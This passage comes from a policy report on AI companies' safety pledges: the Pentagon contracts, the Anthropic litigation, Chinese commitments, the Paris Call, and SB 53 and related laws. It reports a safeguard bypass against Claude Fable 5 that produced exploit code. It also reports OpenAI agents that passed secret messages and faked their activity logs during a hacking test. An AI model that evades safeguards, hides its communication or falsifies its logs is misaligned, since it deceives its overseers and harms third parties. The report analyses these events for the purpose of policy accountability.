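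OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. This would be a real protection, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive much more easily than Congress can rewrite a law. But the published wording gives a date only for the directive on weapons. The years it gives for the statutes are those in which Congress first passed them, and its reference to "Department policy" has no date. OpenAI released only what it called the relevant language, so unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later changes apply.

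### Who checks OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI argues that its safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's because they do not depend on the contract alone. It runs the models on its own cloud system, keeps control of the safety software, and has staff with security clearances working with the Pentagon. It says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly with classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests. Anthropic had nothing comparable, because it handed over a finished model and could not see how the Pentagon used it.

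This is a real advantage, but what OpenAI can learn from it is limited. A classifier can recognise a request to profile a named American, but it would have more trouble with a request to match two lists of numbers, one of which is phone locations. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask what the lists are, but they could not tell the public, and no outside body checks their work. The Pentagon also plans a working group with AI companies, which OpenAI describes as a forum for dialogue, not an inspector.

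OpenAI also says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would have to run on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a weapon that was still connected. Limiting the models to the cloud therefore makes this use harder but does not rule it out.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Anthropic's experience makes that threat less convincing, because the Pentagon had just shown how it might treat a supplier that insisted on its own terms.

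The Information published what it said was a February 27 memo to staff in which Amodei called the safety layer agreed in the deal "safety theater" and much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon "straight up lies". He wrote this before the March amendment, and he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

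Some employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google staff filed in the D.C. Circuit on March 13, acting in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 people working at leading AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understood the technology and its dangers. Google's staff protested against Project Maven in 2018 to change their own company's conduct, whereas these employees were defending a competitor's right to refuse, which did not require their employers to give anything up.

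### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress passed both to protect government systems from tampering, but they define a supply chain risk differently.

Lin interpreted a 2010 law that applies to the Pentagon and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. She held that these words describe covert attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. For example, he had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

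The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, extract data from, or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit held, by two votes to one, that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive. Under that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

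The majority thought the two rulings could both stand. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges did not dispute Lin's findings that the 2010 law requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none.

The judges also described Claude differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy once the Pentagon had installed the model. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions beforehand, through training, so that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", in the opinion's words as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both descriptions are plausible, because a company cannot switch off a model it no longer controls, but the model will still tend to refuse what it was trained to refuse.

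Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether it had done so because of that speech. The different laws in the two cases do not explain this disagreement, since the same Constitution applied to both.

The D.C. Circuit concluded from the order of events that the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused a contract term, not because of its safety advocacy. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Negotiations continued even after Amodei's January essay, and the government acted only after Anthropic's final refusal. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

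Lin drew the opposite conclusion from mostly the same dates. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm. Nobody at the Pentagon mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press, and the punishment came the day after Amodei published his refusal.

The timeline doesn't show whether Lin or the D.C. Circuit is right, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in public at the same time. Most of the other evidence favours Lin. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government was also still close to a deal with Anthropic on March 4, which is odd if it thought the company might sabotage its systems. The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view is that on February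 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened the designation expressly to get the contract term. If Anthropic had accepted, he would probably not have carried out the threat, whatever Amodei had written in January.

The two cases also differ in how much of the government's response each court was judging. Lin was judging the designation, Trump's order to every agency, and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic. A contract dispute with the Pentagon does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much closer to an ordinary purchasing decision.

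Lin also held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard its reply before acting, because the matter was not urgent. The D.C. Circuit, however, thought a chance to object afterwards was enough.

### What the ruling means for other suppliers

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so cover only hostile or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

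The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives examples of ordinary commercial features that might count as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading. Many software companies can change a program by sending an update, or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

OpenAI's contract also seems to fit the definition. OpenAI can update its safety software while the Pentagon is using the models, and has said it will use that software to enforce its red lines. This gives it more continuing control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, which suggests that its objection to Anthropic was not about technical control. But OpenAI now depends on the Pentagon's goodwill, because a future defense secretary who disliked its safeguards could cite the Anthropic ruling.

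In the two-company game, a penalty for breaking a promise can make the promise worth keeping. The Pentagon instead penalized Anthropic for keeping a promise, and a competitor took the business the same day. Other AI companies can see the penalty and the lost business, so they have less reason to promise limits on military use than they had in 2025.

Even so, it is unclear how widely the exclusion applies. As of October 19, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to enforce it broadly, according to Steptoe. Contractors also do not know whether the ban on using Claude "as part of the performance" of a contract covers, for example, an accounting program with Claude built into it. Some may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, which would bring back part of the wider boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

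### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The company warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

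The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent also helps Anthropic. The government's appeal against Lin's temporary March order has been on hold at both sides' request while they waited for the D.C. Circuit, so both rulings stand for now.

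## Foreign investors, export controls and Chinese companies

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic as a customer, but governments can also affect AI companies' pledges by investing in the companies, deciding which products they may export, and competing with each other for the lead in AI. Companies and officials often cite that competition as a reason to promise less.

### The argument about China

One argument against restraint is that if American companies hold back, Chinese ones will overtake them and an authoritarian state will control the most powerful AI. Google made a version of this argument in 2025 when it dropped its ban on weapons work, saying that democracies should lead. Meta made one to justify supplying Llama to the US military, and Amodei made one in November 2026 against halting AI development.

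American officials have also resisted international agreements for fear of slowing the industry down. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance complained that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign the closing statement. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Olson thinks the likely reason was fear of China, where DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that rivalled ChatGPT. This is plausible, but the American government did not give it as a reason.

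The argument works only against promises that slow a company down. A pause does, but publishing a safety report or refusing to help watch American citizens slows a company very little.

How much a pause would help Chinese companies also depends on the length of the American lead and on which companies pause. If American companies were six months ahead and all of them paused for six weeks, they would lose just under a quarter of their lead. If only one paused, the country would lose almost none of it, because another American company is close behind. A company that cites China as its reason for not pausing alone therefore probably has more to fear from its American rivals than from Chinese ones.

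Developing AI faster may not protect America's lead over China, because a Chinese company that steals an American model, or trains its own on the American model's answers, benefits from every American advance. If that happens, an American company that holds a model back until it can protect the weights may lengthen the lead.

Finally, the argument assumes that China winning the race would be worse than the accidents that rushing makes more likely. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, the risk of disaster rises with enmity between the teams, so American and Chinese developers who fear each other's success could make the race more dangerous for both countries.

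The argument would be much weaker if Chinese companies also held models back, or if their government made them. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that China and 57 other countries signed the February 2025 statement. Signing it is poor evidence of restraint, because the statement dealt mostly with economic opportunities and asked for almost nothing on safety. Britain refused to sign partly because the statement lacked practical detail. Chinese companies' own promises are better evidence.

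### The Chinese industry's commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry body with government backing. The signatories included most of the country's leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Ant Group, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary also signed. They made six commitments:

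1. Put a named leader and a specialised team in charge of AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", and manage risks from development through to deployment.
2. Test models before releasing or updating them, with experts who try to make them misbehave.
3. Protect training data from tampering, and encrypt users' data.
4. Secure the software and hardware that run the models, simulate attacks on them, and prepare for incidents.
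5. Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including loss of control, and share the findings.

The Chinese companies promised to test all their models, including updates. Many of the commitments the White House brokered in 2023 were narrower, applying only to models more powerful than any released at the time. But the Chinese companies set no dates and named nobody to judge whether they had complied. They did not promise to publish their "baselines", or to stop if a model crossed one. For large models, they gave priority to testing reliability in fields such as education, healthcare and finance, and did not mention biological weapons.

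Chinese law already required some of what AI companies pledged. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Officials can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, which no American regulator had routine power to do. The rules are mainly about content. For example, companies must not generate material that undermines state power. They must also respect privacy and intellectual property.

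The promises on testing and data therefore partly repeat the law. The promises on infrastructure and on research into loss of control go beyond it. So does the promise to manage risks during development, because the Interim Measures do not cover models that a company never offers to the public. Only these additions count as pledges as this report uses the term.

### Why so few Chinese companies publish frameworks

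Critics point out that most Chinese companies have not published a safety framework. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for publishing one. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba and Zhipu a D- and DeepSeek an F.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision, also come with little published safety information. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading agents, based on public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. Only one of the five Chinese agents had any published safety framework or compliance standard. Five agents is a small sample, and the rest of the industry was not much more open about test results. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had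 their own safety reports.

The best reply to the critics is that publishing is a substitute for regulation, and Chinese companies already answer to a regulator. An American company publishes its safety rules partly because nobody else has the job of checking them. A Chinese company has to satisfy officials before it launches a chatbot, so it gains less by explaining itself to the public. Publishing less does not mean that Chinese developers ignore extreme risks. The *Individual Signatories* list of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for governments to agree on things AI must never do, includes Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu, among its first names. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework that companies could adopt, with thresholds for severe risks.

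This reply helps explain the companies' silence but does less to justify it. Officials do not publish their assessments, which focus mostly on what a chatbot will say rather than whether it could help someone make a weapon. The assessments also cover services offered to the Chinese public, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the weights of their models. Someone in Brazil can download and run one without involving any Chinese regulator, and has to rely on what the company has disclosed.

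Without published thresholds, nobody can tell when the Seoul commitments would require Zhipu, 01.AI or MiniMax to stop. American companies therefore have little reason to count on Chinese restraint. Chinese companies have reason for similar doubts, because four leading American developers have weakened their own promises to pause.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic has relied heavily on the idea that democracies should lead in AI. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that democracies need to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". Earlier that year, the company reportedly refused Saudi money on national security grounds.

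In July 2025, WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he acknowledged the investment would "enrich dictators". He called this "a real downside" but thought that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

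His reason was that the region had, by his estimate, $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He distinguished between taking money and giving up control, and still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because a government that hosts the hardware could seize it. He also saw that investors might gain influence without any formal rights, since a company that hopes for more money later may hesitate to offend them. Anthropic told WIRED that it still wanted the supply chain for frontier AI to stay in America, and that AI could also serve the Middle East commercially.

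Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped to lead another in February 2026.

Anthropic had never publicly promised to refuse Gulf money, so it did not break a pledge. Amodei could also say that democracies still set the terms, since the founders' votes leave other shareholders little formal power. But his message is better evidence for Hermle and Leicht's argument about investors than the end of the pause commitment was, because in it the chief executive himself said that the company's need for capital had overridden his preference.

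Amodei's reasoning could justify many other concessions. If a careful company does good only by staying at the frontier, then anything that keeps it there looks responsible, including taking money from governments it considers dangerous. His limit on data centres therefore matters, and outsiders can check it fairly easily because a large data centre is hard to hide.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

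Governments have mostly pushed companies to promise less, but in June 2026 the American government demanded more restraint than Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, with safeguards that blocked high-risk cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then reported a way around the safeguards. According to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), their technique got the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them.

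On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using either model, "whether inside or outside the United States". The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes, citizens of allied countries. Under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States.

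CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check the citizenship of all its users. Its other models stayed available. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after the two models had been offline for 19 days.

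Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. At first, customers could use only half their normal weekly allowance. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic also proposed a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious such bypasses are.

Anthropic objected to the order, describing the bypass as narrow and saying it had received no detailed written explanation, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But the company did want officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

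The government had some reason to act, because outsiders had got past a safeguard that made the release acceptable, and Anthropic built a much better defence against the technique within three weeks. But export controls were a poor tool. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass, even though a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have used the model to fix it. Americans lost access to the bypass only because Anthropic decided to shut the models down completely.

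Friedman wanted elected governments, not executives, to make decisions like this. The Commerce Department was more accountable than Anthropic in that sense, but it acted without published criteria or a hearing. Anthropic also had reason to doubt that officials cared only about safety, because less than four months earlier the same administration had moved to blacklist the company for putting too many limits on its models.

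### Review before release

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a review of new models. The order directed agencies to develop classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and let developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

The review was voluntary, but the suspension gave companies a strong reason to take part. OpenAI limited its June 26 preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-vetted partners, with wider release expected in the second half of July. AI Central reported that Google was holding similar talks before its next flagship launch.

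The review lets someone outside the company see a model before the public does, which corrects a common weakness of company pledges. If every leading American company takes part, none falls behind the others by waiting. But because the tests are classified, the public cannot learn what standard a model had to meet, or whether officials applied it equally to a company they favoured and one they were fighting in court.

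The review and the suspension also weaken the argument about China. Chinese companies do not have to wait for American officials, so each delay gives them time to catch up, just as a company's own pause would. The administration accepted those delays when it was worried about security. But it also wanted to keep powerful models away from foreign rivals, which could justify a delay even to someone who cares only about the race with China.

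The order alarmed American allies. At the G7 summit in France five days later, President Emmanuel Macron called it a "strictly nationalist" reaction, although he welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that he warned American companies they could lose value if they abruptly cut off access, and promised more money for French AI. Aidan Gomez urged the G7 to produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the first, which would benefit Cohere, the Canadian company he runs. Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing.

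### The Paris Call

Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on November 9 for a meeting that produced the Paris Call. They declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone, in a text the Dutch government published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color describes the promises in the most detail in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

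| Who made the promise | What they promised | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and known risks | Yes, though not whether a report is complete |
| Developers | Help qualified independent experts to evaluate models | Partly, if the experts may speak freely |
| Developers | Set up ways to interrupt a model's operation | Hardly, until something goes wrong |
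| Governments | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders | Yes, if they pass laws |
| All signatories | Agree on a common way to evaluate risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Yes |
| All signatories | Put test results that are not sensitive into a public repository, in a standard format | Yes |
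| All signatories | Strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents | Only if they publish the warnings |

Developers promised to have a way of stopping a model, but did not say when they would use it. In Seoul, companies had promised to stop if a model's risks stayed above their thresholds, and had accepted a deadline for publishing those thresholds. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement of the Paris Call included no timetable or penalties.

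*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the document lacked teeth. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, liked the document's contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". His doubt is reasonable, since companies missed even the firm deadline they accepted in Seoul.

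France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, as did ten companies and four non-profit groups. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report based on the Canadian government's announcement, lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

The American treasury secretary attended and the prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part, but none of the three countries signed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, and Britain planned to raise AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. China, Google and Meta did not join either.

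The ten companies that signed the Paris Call are a weaker group than the Seoul signatories. Only five of them had signed in Seoul, and the other five are mostly small developers that do not compete at the frontier. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Zhipu signed in Seoul but not in Paris. Fear of losing to China does not explain their absence well, because the Paris Call does not require any company to hold back a model.

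Mistral signed the Paris Call, although as of June 2026 it still had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. The public repository would make such a gap easier to see, because anyone could look up which companies had contributed results. The signatories have not said when the repository will open.

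## When a pledge can be enforced in law

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call face no fines for ignoring them, but breaking other promises can now lead to fines or lawsuits. Some newer laws require companies to do what they publicly promised, and older laws punish companies that mislead consumers, investors or donors.

| Law | Who can act | Against what | Possible cost to the company |
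|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 1, 2026 | State attorney general | Breaking the company's own safety framework, misleading statements, missing reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, in force from January 1, 2027 | State attorney general | Similar failures | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with fines for developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | European Commission | Failing duties that the EU's code of practice spells out | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
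| State consumer protection law | State attorneys general | Misleading the public | $2,500 per violation in California and up to $10,000 in Florida, plus court orders |
| Federal consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Misleading consumers | Usually a binding order first, then fines for breaking it |
| Securities law | Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Misleading investors | Shareholders' losses, and fines |
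| Charity law | Attorneys general, sometimes donors | Using a charity's assets for other purposes | Returning the assets or changing the company's structure |

### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers. Its main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), such a company must:

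1. Publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and models used only inside the company, and comply with it.
2. Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.
3. Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.
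5. Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.
6. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

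SB 53 does not set minimum thresholds or safeguards, so each company decides which commitments will bind it. A company can also change those commitments, and it has 30 days after a change to tell the public. If the law required advance notice, people could object before a weaker version took effect.

Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. In spring 2026 Gallagher reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, a rate that brings in $1 million in less than half an hour. A court could find several violations in one episode, but the law has no rule for counting them. A fine this size will not outweigh the gain from releasing a major model early, so any deterrence has to come mostly from the publicity.

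SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role with power to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so if Tomek Korbak sued OpenAI under SB 53 over his dismissal, his contacts with METR would give him little help. His internal warnings might help him more. If he showed that they were protected and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed him anyway.

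### Why the Hugging Face break-in went unreported to the state

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. At a state hearing in August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside tests designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during a hacking test, so the official's answer probably depended on how much the incident raised the risk of catastrophe. People could reasonably disagree about that, since about 700 agents had attacked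 another company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Mark Brakel's test is whether companies support writing their promises into law, and this request counts in OpenAI's favour. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

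In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the break-in. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

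### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, argued that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

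In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its indirect tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker model already led public tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and said the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, adds that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

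Sincerely misreading its own rule may not protect OpenAI under SB 53. The law excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's reading was wrong, and the Legislature has told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, which helps the state. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by rewriting the rule before the release and publishing its reasons.

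The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It has not announced any finding on the complaint.

### A reason to promise less

Making a promise legally enforceable increases the penalty for breaking it, which can discourage companies from making precise promises. Suppose a precise promise earns a company 3 points of goodwill, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the company will have to break it. If the company would lose 20 points of reputation by breaking it, the expected loss is 2 points and the promise is worth making. If a new law adds a penalty of 15 points, the expected loss rises to 3.5 points, and the company does better with a vaguer promise that it is unlikely to break.

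Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy for legal compliance, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, the new document defines levels of risk without attaching binding protections to them. Anthropic therefore has a detailed policy that it treats as voluntary and a legally binding one that leaves it much more discretion.

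A reasonable defence of keeping Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary is that it may have let the company stay candid. Anthropic has published a list of its own shortfalls under the policy. If the policy were legally binding, that list would be a set of admissions, and the company's lawyers would probably have advised it to publish less.

It is unclear whether a company can separate its promises like this. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition, so a prosecutor could argue that Anthropic must comply with both documents. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could break the law by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy.

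Legislators could reduce this side effect by setting minimum standards, which would limit how far a company could weaken its own rules. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks SB 53's flexibility is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to write good technical rules. His objection to fixed standards is strong for tests of dangerous abilities, but weaker for simple duties such as giving notice of changes. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a middle course in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

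### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. They adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

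New York's act will require large developers to publish frameworks and adhere to them, as in California. The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York could therefore respond to vague frameworks without a new law, as far as the act allows.

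The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it meets the same duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

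Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework, follows it, and reports to the Commission's AI Office. It must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. This is close to a pause commitment, but the company still writes the criteria. The possible fines are much larger than in America. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe the EU up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines for only four months.

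### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Bonta Sounds Alarm* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without requiring companies to have safety frameworks, Gallagher notes.

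A president cannot repeal a state law by ordering agencies to challenge it, and California's SB 53 was still in force in the autumn of 2026. But federal law can override it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a defence contract could release a company from some of its duties under the act.

### When a broken promise misleads the public

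Consumer protection law can apply to any promise a company makes, including voluntary ones. The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In the best-known example, Facebook accepted a binding order in 2012 to settle FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

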